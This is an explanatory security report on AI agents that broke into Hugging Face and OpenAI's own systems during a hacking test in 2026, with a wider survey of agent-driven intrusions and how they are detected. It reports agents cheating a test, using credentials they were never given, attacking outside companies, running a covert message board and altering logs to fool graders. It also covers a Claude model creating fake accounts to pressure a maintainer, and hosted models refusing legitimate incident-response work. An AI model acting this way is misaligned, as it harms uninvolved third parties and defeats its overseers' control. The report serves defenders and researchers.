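One control, branch protection, stopped the agents when they tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. This setting blocks unapproved changes to shared code, so the agents' valid credentials were not enough.

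The criminal told Unit 42 during ransom negotiations that AI had done the work. Extortionists have reasons to exaggerate, but the investigators also found parallel calls to several models, markdown files that passed information between agents, and scripts that a model had very probably written. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a wider survey of such campaigns from that November, also found standard tools alongside distinct traces of agents. The audit could help responders find weaknesses to fix, but it is a poor guide to removing the intruder because its author had good reason to leave out a working way back in.

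### Weeks of access or hours of theft

| Intrusion | Longest period documented | Means of keeping access |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government bodies | 9 days across six victims | Compromised credentials |
| GTG-50029, the activist | About a month, on stolen AI keys | Web plugin, altered backups |
| Marimo notebook | 69 minutes | Copied credentials |
| Six-hour credential theft | Under 6 hours | Copied credentials |
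| UNC6508 | Over a year in some networks | No known link to its AI model |
| Taiwan's government | About 4 days | Cracked accounts |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | About 3 weeks, on one stolen AI key | New keys, forged sessions, backdoors |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not given | Enrolled devices, renewed tokens, implants |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | Under 10 hours | Five overlapping methods |

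Only three of these cases show access that lasted for weeks. In two of them, the intruders held a key to an AI service for that long and used it to power attacks on other organisations. In the third, UNC6508's long stays have no known connection to the AI model it used. None of the cases documents an agent that decided on its own to stay inside a victim's network and did so for weeks.

GTG-20006 comes closest, and its methods suggest that maintaining access may not require much intelligence. A scheduled job that renews a token is an ordinary program that makes no decisions. Agents helped more with setting up such methods across many accounts. In Unit 42's case they did so in a few hours, but the attack ended in a ransom demand, so it gives little evidence of how long the access would have lasted.

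The short times in the table show how long the thefts took. The stolen credentials may remain valid for years afterward, as the AWS keys in Google Cloud's case seem to have done.

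## AI agents under test that broke into real systems, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given them a hacking test on its own research systems, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They exploited several software flaws and used credentials to move from one system to the next.

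### Why the agents attacked

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

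OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these are probably impossible because the flaw gives no route to the flag. OpenAI had trained the research model for perseverance, and its agents rarely gave up. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to calculate the flag from public information. They didn't simply submit it, because the ExploitGym paper led them to expect a grader that also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, without attacking Hugging Face.

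Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent meant to steal the test's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked and hoped to find clues in records of other people's ExploitGym runs. Their explanation is probably more accurate, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions.

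Some agents recognised that they had no permission. One reasoned that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then noted that it still had a goal to reach. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already in contact with one another when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents reached the internet from their isolated test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages.

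### The chain of credentials

The chain of events began at OpenAI, where many of the test environments shared one low-privilege credential for Artifactory. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw to turn that credential into an administrator token, and within 25 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI discovered the accounts in early July, after heavy use had crashed the server. It rebuilt the server and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

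On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the company's own site, presumably left there by accident by their owners. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, not 14, but either number was enough because the agents only needed an account that could upload data. Some agents also tried to open their own accounts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction from public evidence, describes attempts to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that block automated sign-ups. OpenAI has seen no sign that any of these attempts succeeded in creating an account, so the agents depended on other people's tokens.

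Early the next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. One of Hugging Face's servers processed the file and returned some of the server's own settings, including production secrets, the credentials a company's live systems use to reach one another. Twenty-six minutes later, an agent had posted them where hundreds of other agents could read them.

That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on the machines that process datasets, which Hugging Face calls workers. There they found more credentials, including temporary ones for the company's cloud. One agent wrote a small control program for the workers and used a public Hugging Face dataset as its command-and-control channel. The program checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Workers handle datasets all day, so a connection to a dataset would not look unusual by its destination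 alone.

SecureLayer7 analyzed Hugging Face's published timeline and traced the rest of the intrusion to one stored secret, which exposed 136 keys. These included a key for Hugging Face's VPN and a credential for the tool that manages access to its clusters, the groups of machines that run its services. An agent used that credential to list about 54 destinations. The agents had administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on a single worker.

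The agents also took material that Hugging Face used to sign tokens. On 12 July, they used it to forge a token and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a test closely related to ExploitGym.

Hugging Face restricted network access to its code repositories, so a repository credential alone did not open them from outside. Late on 12 July, agents used the VPN key to enrol an outside machine in the company's private network. The machine was a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using to run CyberGym, and agents had taken control of it three days earlier. Once enrolled, it could connect much as an employee's laptop would. Within two hours, agents were downloading source code through it, and they took four private repositories in all.

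On 13 July, agents again targeted OpenAI's systems. They ran code on the rebuilt Artifactory server, stole the key it used to sign its tokens and forged an administrator token, which they used to list the server's users, groups and permissions. The key belonged to OpenAI, was separate from the signing material from Hugging Face, and gave access only to OpenAI's server.

The times in OpenAI's report show how long each stolen credential remained useful:

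| Credential | Agents obtained it (UTC) | Later use (UTC) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed user tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | 11 July, 04:35: upload of the malicious dataset | 19 hours |
| First production secrets | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, 05:04: shared with other agents | 26 minutes |
| Hugging Face's VPN key | 11 July, 20:18 | 12 July, 22:59: outside machine enrolled | 27 hours |
| Artifactory's signing key | 13 July, 08:46 | 13 July, 09:16: forged token used on the server | 30 minutes |
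| Copies of the signing key | Left behind by earlier agents | 19 July: new administrator token | About 6 days after the theft |

Only an automatic process could have revoked the production secrets within 26 minutes. The VPN key, however, sat unused for more than a day. If Hugging Face had known of the theft and cancelled the key that evening, the agents could not have used it to enrol the machine.

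In total, agents ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, with a peak on 11 July. The count covers the whole campaign, including the agents' actions on the Modal container and the two days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

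The agents stole little for an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to the two tests, although they had credentials for much more, including production databases, the company's messaging platform and dozens of outside services. The agents also changed a private source repository and triggered an automated build, but the change never reached production.

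Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. When the disclosure was published, the company did not yet know whose agents they were.

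### Added accounts and plug-ins

The two administrator accounts of 26 June are an ordinary form of persistence. The agents also installed plug-ins on the Artifactory server. These scripts extend what the server can do, and from 29 June they let the agents run commands on it.

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and built a new one, so it did not have to find every change. On 9 July, agents tried to become administrators of the new server and failed. They obtained only anonymous access tokens, though these were valid for a year.

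Agents had held administrator access for about nine days. OpenAI was running them inside its own network, so they had not needed the accounts to get in. The accounts let agents in later runs use the higher privileges already gained without repeating the break-in. No operator had wanted this access, whereas GTG-1002's agent created its backdoor account for a group of spies.

After the theft of the signing key on 13 July, agents could again act as administrators. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Deleting only the accounts with the two names from June would have left most of the 22 in place.

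At Hugging Face, the agents relied more on running programs. SecureLayer7 describes a set of these programs, spread over eleven machines, that restarted after being deleted, so removing their containers was not enough. This is one reason to rebuild machines, as Hugging Face did, rather than clean them.

The Modal container was a separate way back in. Revoking the credential used to enrol it would not necessarily have removed it, and the same was true of the devices that GTG-20006 enrolled in its victims' Microsoft 365 organisations.

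### The message board

OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work alone. On 12 May, an agent on a training task unrelated to hacking could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own, using the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. By late June, the agents were using these notes to exchange commands, results and stolen credentials.

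The server rebuild in early July erased the board, and OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new runs. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents re-created the board two days later by writing messages into the names of folders on the server. They could create these folders without logging in, so the new board used no stolen credential that OpenAI could revoke.

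The new server held none of the old messages, so the agents could not have learned of the first board there. But OpenAI had trained the research model while that board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. The company thinks this made later agents more likely to think of using Artifactory as a board.

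If this is right, the clean-up removed the messages but left a learned habit in the model. An outside intruder's habits would matter little once a clean-up had removed every way in, but OpenAI's agents started each run with limited but legitimate access to the same server, so the habit was enough for them to recreate the board.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

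The board let agents use credentials they had not stolen themselves. On 11 July, one agent posted a production credential from Hugging Face. An agent in a separate run used it to recover credentials for the company's cloud storage, tested them, and reported on the board that they worked. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a production credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. According to an account on programmer Simon Willison's weblog of an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, agents also used the board constantly as they moved through OpenAI's own systems, and progressed quickly because so many worked in parallel.

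GTG-1002's agents had kept similar records in text files so that a later session or another team could continue from them. The board served the same purpose during the attack, for hundreds of readers at once. It also helped when an agent was close to its work limit. The agent that set up the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to many others.

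At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. The 11 agents they identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all ended by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents enrolled the Modal container in the VPN more than 21 hours later. OpenAI's report does not trace how the VPN key reached them, so the key may not have come through the board. Still, the sequence shows that stopping the leading agents does not end an intrusion if others can obtain what those agents collected.

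The board did not always help the attack. One agent complained that another's control programs on Hugging Face's workers were blocking its own and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Messages could also overcome an agent's caution. One agent paused after recognising that its task did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

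When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on 13 July, one agent noticed that a token for a private code host had expired, considered making a new one and decided to wait. Another assumed that a service was overloaded and planned to try again later. A third concluded that its token was invalid and posted a warning that this route no longer worked. If responders revoke stolen credentials one at a time, every other agent can read a warning like that and switch to a credential that still works. Revoking them all at once gives the agents less time to switch.

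On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Unlike GTG-1002's files, these repositories were on a server that the responders controlled, so they could read the messages and shut the repositories down. Disabling them could not remove every copy of the credentials, because agents had also shared files through Hugging Face datasets and an account on an outside storage service. They had got into that account with a password or token that somebody had exposed online. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Each owner had to replace a credential despite having no part in the test.

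### Key material reused on 19 July

Six days after agents stole Artifactory's signing key, agents running on a different model used it again in a separate test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this model as a relative of GPT-6 Astra. It had gone through different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

Its agents found the key in a part of Artifactory's storage that they could read without logging in. The earlier agents had left it there encrypted, along with what was needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The later agents decrypted the key and forged a new administrator token. The server accepted the token because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft and the key was still in use.

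As OpenAI points out, agents that could create a new administrator credential at any time did not have to keep an implant on the server. The new agents also did not need to repeat the 13 July attack, which had depended on a previously unknown flaw.

RAND had seen something similar in its tests, where one model used another model's progress on the same target. The July case happened on a real company's systems. It broadens the usual idea of persistence because the agents that stole the key did not have to return for others, which had no part in the theft, to use what they had left behind. OpenAI's report does not indicate that anyone planned a handover.

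OpenAI found that agents had copied a signing key to an outside site. Deleting the files from Artifactory would have kept the next agent from finding them there, but only replacing the key could make every copy useless. On 20 July, OpenAI also cut off its research environment's access to Artifactory, and it later removed the Artifactory server from that environment altogether. These steps left agents there with no way to present a forged token to the server.

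On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research cloud, which the company rebuilt from scratch. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the chain that led into Hugging Face. That is fair for the attack itself, but an account of persistence should consider the events of June and July together. Agents lost administrator access to Artifactory in the rebuild of early July, regained it on 13 July by stealing the key, and used a copy of that key on 19 July. Different agents held access at each stage, and the last group ran on a different model.

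### Unauthorised credentials in other tasks and tests

OpenAI's agents had already used other people's credentials in less extreme conditions than those of the research model's agents, which were under unusual pressure, with impossible tasks, large budgets and few safeguards. On 13 May, an agent in the same training experiment as the protein request needed the same file. It had permission to browse the web, and when ordinary searches failed, it continued looking with a Hugging Face token that somebody had exposed online.

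On 26 May, agents working on a research task found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site, through which they could send requests to other websites. OpenAI has no evidence linking this incident to the July intrusion. In both cases, a token's owner would have seen activity from a valid credential and might reasonably have suspected a human thief.

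In another training example, an agent had to make a post on a test version of a social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrative privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training system scored this as a success and rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

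Ordinary users of OpenAI's products should see much less of this behaviour. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and covers one test. An organisation that runs agents with its own instructions and gives them access to a machine with many stored credentials has little reason to be reassured by it.

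Models from other developers also look for ways around a test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AISI found all five leading models it examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8 and 14%, which AISI regards as a lower bound. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than its target. These rates do not measure how often a model used a credential that nobody had given it. An attack confined to the test's own machines is also much less serious than one on another company.

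Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic was also involved in breakouts that July, and OpenAI later said that incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from its own. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

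Fake accounts are harder to deal with than stolen ones in one respect, because they have no rightful owner to notice and report the activity. The project's maintainer or the site that hosts the accounts has to recognise that they are fake.

Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

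## How the Hugging Face intrusion was noticed, missed and reconstructed

OpenAI's security monitoring flagged its agents two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's software later detected the attack. Neither warning led to a quick response. OpenAI reports no alerts between 8 and 19 July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | Signal | What it showed | What followed |
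|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team's own observation | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Port sweeps inside the research network | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | A server outage, then an alert | Unauthorised accounts, plug-ins and changed settings | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
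| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's model-assisted triage | Several signals that together pointed to a compromise | The alert did not page the on-call team |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI's own account describes only what one internal team saw, and the people in charge of incident response may not have heard about it. As late as 6 July, it was not apparent to them that the message board existed.

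Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had also told executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report on the exchange, based on emails the newspaper had seen. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed. The emails could not have identified this attack, but they suggest that people inside the company already knew about the gaps in monitoring.

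The alert of 27 June was much more specific. It was for a port sweep, a scan that tries the same kind of connection on many machines to find out which services they run. Intruders often do this soon after they enter a network. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. Despite this fairly complete diagnosis, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Scanning may have looked normal for a hacking test, although each ExploitGym task concerns one program and does not require an agent to explore OpenAI's network.

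The monitoring tool had also missed agents creating two administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before. Nobody found the accounts until 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the agents from executing commands through plug-ins, which they first did two days later. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that came from later runs, which exploited a different flaw on a rebuilt server.

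OpenAI discovered the accounts partly by luck, because responders noticed the unusual activity only while restoring the server after the 4 July crash. Agents that made fewer requests might have kept their accounts longer.

This time OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. But it treated the discovery as a break-in to one server and did not address the agents' habit of exchanging messages, which the 27 June responders had already noticed. After tests resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC.

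The eleven days without an alert were a failure to detect. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses models to examine agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It improved that monitoring with hindsight. Somebody would still have had to stop the test, which nobody did on 27 June.

### Hugging Face's late response

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the few signals that matter from the output of its security tools. In its 16 July disclosure, the company says that correlating several of these signals revealed the compromise.

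Summaries of the company's later technical timeline disagree about what went wrong next. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the system linked the signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that the system did not link the signals while the attack was running.

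The difference matters because it determines whether a company needs to get better at connecting its signals or at alerting a responder once they are connected. Hatagale's version fits the disclosure better. It also fits the fix Hugging Face made, since a serious signal there now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

Those words probably refer to the timing of the attack. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker on Saturday 11 July at 16:07 UTC. Their last recorded action came 46 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their network access. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fell on weekends too, though OpenAI does not blame its staffing.

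### The alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, a kind of call that typically checks, obtains or changes credentials. The calls came from roles that belonged to the research Artifactory servers. A role is a set of cloud permissions that a program can take on. The tool reacted to the roles' behavior, which a check for valid credentials alone would have missed because the roles were legitimate.

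Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Every agent action in OpenAI's event list for that day falls between those two times. At 14:43 the agents stole the tokens they used to read 956 secrets. They had full control of an underlying machine by 15:59, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account.

The 956 secrets included the monitoring tool's credentials, which might have let an intruder interfere with the tool, although OpenAI describes no attempt to do so. Unlike in June, the staff stopped the test. A response time of five and a half hours would be respectable against a human team that needs days to move through a network, but these agents reached the central store of secrets in less than three hours.

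### How matching credentials linked the cases

Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it when it published its disclosure. It suspected a framework built for security research, which was close to the truth. It also reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

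A shared credential is good evidence of a link but not proof, because two intruders can steal the same one. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, where others could have found them too. OpenAI therefore says that the match made a single incident "possible". Hugging Face's investigators had found two more matches, the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Together, these matches made coincidence unlikely. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

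If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection, provided Hugging Face already had the server's name. OpenAI's tests were still running, and agents did not read the 956 secrets until two days later. But a company that calls as a worried customer has little reason to check the attacker's traces against its own servers.

### Reading 17,000 events

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. According to Hatagale, the company recovered the agents' own logs from the Modal container they had used as a base. The logs covered both the attack and the time before the agents entered Hugging Face, so investigators could see preparations that no detector on the company's machines would have recorded.

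The log was difficult to review because it held more than 17,000 events, and a person who spent one minute on each would need over 290 hours. Hugging Face used analysis agents based on a language model to rebuild the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real effects from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would normally expect.

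Only 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions, about 0.3%, moved data out, so reading just a sample could have missed them all. A random sample of 100 actions would contain none of them about 73% of the time.

The agents had also compressed and scrambled much of what they stole. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. The analysis model found the rest after it identified the encoding and recovered the key, which the agents had left in their own logs. Most of these additional secrets were access tokens.

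If an intruder had taken 400 credentials and a plain search found only 100 of them, revoking just those 100 during the clean-up would leave the other 300 working. Hugging Face reduced that risk by replacing other secrets as a precaution.

### Hosted models that refused the evidence

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for this analysis after first trying leading commercial models through their providers' services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and malicious files. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the blocked tasks included malware analysis and incident response. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's, and both summaries of the technical timeline name Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work, though apparently not all of it.

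Hugging Face attributes the refusals to safeguards that could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Model providers have good reason to doubt what users say about themselves, since the operators of GTG-1002 had also claimed to be doing defensive work. But the refusals came when every hour of delay left stolen credentials unidentified for longer.

Hugging Face then used its own machines to run a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, that Nvidia had compressed. GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through AISI's simulated intrusion, but it could still decode the records of a real one. This suggests that a defender's model need not match the attacker's in every skill. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, from going to an outside company.

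Hugging Face contained the attack by closing the flaws, revoking credentials and rebuilding machines. GLM-5.2 helped investigators understand the attack, but the headline *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) overstates the model's role.

Hatagale argues that attackers have unlimited time to talk a model out of its restrictions, while a defender under attack has none. That may be true in general, but in this case nobody had to persuade OpenAI's models, because OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face did not yet know this when it described the imbalance, and it said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident.

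### What each side's records added

OpenAI reconstructed the events from its own records. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, and Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' messages and reasoning. The agents had sometimes tried to fool the automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. In the cases OpenAI observed, none of these attempts to manipulate the record of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

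The accounts fill gaps in one another. Agents took Hugging Face's VPN key at 20:18 on 11 July, and OpenAI's event list shows no use of it for the next 27 hours. But Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, records agents using it to enrol one of the company's compromised machines at 21:23 that evening. Hugging Face therefore had about an hour to cancel the key before its first known use.

The accounts also differ on source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate working copies of the code). A month later, OpenAI described agents modifying a private repository on a branch that was later deleted. The deletion may explain why the review found nothing.

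### The clean-up of 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (groups of one or more containers that a cluster runs as a unit) that agents had created. They also disabled the 311 repositories that carried the agents' messages, removed 22 administrator accounts, and blocked the routes agents had used to take control of Artifactory and the cluster.

These steps dealt with the known access. In case there was more, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, a database and the storage systems. It also blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in the company.

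OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, could switch off the intruder. By 23 July it had reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away the models' parameters. Two days later it halted all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still running, with little traffic.

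## What autonomy and adaptation change for detection

OpenAI could end its agents' intrusion by switching off the models. The victim of an outside intruder can't do that, and has to recognise an agent from what it does on the victim's systems. Most detectors were built when an intruder was either a program that repeated itself or a person who worked slowly, and an AI agent has something in common with both.

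### Malware, people and agents compared

| Property | Conventional malware | Human intruder | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fixed, or changes by rules its author wrote | Mostly commands typed into existing tools | New commands for each step, and new tools when needed |
| Speed | Very fast, in a set order | Minutes to hours between decisions | Seconds to minutes between decisions |
| Parallel work | Many copies doing the same thing | A few tasks per person | Many agents doing different things |
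| Blocked step | Stops, or tries the next item on a built-in list | Looks for another way, or gives up | Looks for another way at once, and seldom gives up |
| Implant | The malware is the implant | Optional with a working credential | Optional with a working credential |
| Command channel | Often one, with addresses set in advance | A connection for each session | A connection for each session, which can move between services |
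| Memory across sessions | Only what the program stores | Recollection and notes | Written notes that any later agent can use |

Signatures and lists of malicious file hashes are less effective when an agent changes its code, and an agent may not leave a malicious file at all. Hashes can still show whether a trusted file has been altered. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted program image on Artifactory with its own version, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. Checking the stored copy against the original's hash would expose a swap like this, even if the new code had never been seen before.

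Behavioural rules cope better with changing code. The security company Elastic compared its detection rules with Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion and found that they already covered several stages, including when a server that normally processes datasets started a command line. But intruders can also use agents to look for gaps in such rules. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, describes an intruder who had a dozen agents test ways past endpoint products. Within days, the agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques. McKerchar does not say how many worked.

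Agents decide faster than people, but they don't always finish sooner. CrowdStrike's 2025 report put the average breakout time, from entry to the first lateral movement, at about 48 minutes. Sophos found that human intruders took about 11 hours to attack a company's central account directory and about three days to steal data. In the marimo case, the intruder had copied a whole database after 69 minutes. But OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrative access across several clusters, no faster than the 11 hours Sophos found for a roughly similar step. These comparisons are loose because the targets differed a lot.

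An agent's speed makes a late response less useful, though it does not make alerts less accurate. It therefore weakens methods that give analysts a short list of suspicious logins once a day, as Hopper did. Automatic counts of each credential's activity still work, because they do not need an analyst to notice the pattern.

Agents working in parallel are harder to detect with provenance graphs, because this method relies on connected chains of events. HOLMES, which uses such graphs, gave high scores to chains with many stages. If one agent steals a credential and another uses it from elsewhere, the only link between the two steps may be a message that the victim never sees. The graph then contains two short chains with low scores. Elastic recommends rules that detect single outcomes, such as a program collecting cloud credentials, because intruders can evade rules about sequences more easily.

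A blocked step rarely ends an agent's attempt. At Hugging Face, an agent tried to make the dataset service fetch credentials from the cloud's internal address, but a list of permitted addresses blocked the request. The agent then switched to reading files on the server itself, which worked. OpenAI found that obstacles made its agents more likely to act outside their permitted limits. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

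Because an agent can adapt after being blocked, procedures that treat a blocked attempt as a closed case are less reliable, and records of refusals are more valuable. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a stolen machine credential to request lists and secrets that the credential did not cover, and Hugging Face's cluster refused. An ordinary program seldom requests things its account isn't allowed to access, so a run of refusals under one machine identity is a good reason to investigate.

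An agent with working credentials has less need for implants, as was the case for Volt Typhoon's operators. The agents that forged an administrator token on 19 July did not need an implant. Scanners that look for implants therefore miss much of the activity, but login records and cloud audit records still capture it.

The command channel can also change. OpenAI's agents passed instructions and stolen data through several ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, so Elastic doubts that any one domain would remain a useful indicator for long. Blocking web access may not close every channel. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point against the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked web requests but allowed DNS queries, which look up a domain name's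 address, and these could carry commands in and results out. OpenAI fixed the weakness in February 2026, and nobody found evidence of real abuse.

Defenders can still check whether a program has any reason to contact a given kind of service. This works for a database server that suddenly connects to a text-sharing site, but less well for Hugging Face's dataset servers, which connect to datasets all day. An agent that comes in through the victim's VPN and works entirely by remote login needs no separate command channel inside the network.

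An agent's memory across sessions weakens detectors that link events by time or source address. Hopper connected logins within 24 hours of each other, but an agent can read a credential from its notes weeks later and use it from another server. Records organised by credential would still connect the theft to the later use. A honeytoken also works well here, because an agent that copies the fake credential into its notes may pass it to a later agent, which raises an alarm by using it to log in.

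### The traces agents leave

Agents also do things that make them easier to notice than a careful person, most obviously generating a lot of activity. In the earlier example of a company with 10 million logins a day, about one alert in a thousand was real when an intruder made 10 logins. If an agent made 1,000, the same detector would raise 990 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 9% of alerts would be real. Most of the true alerts would also involve the same few accounts or machines, which makes them easier to pick out.

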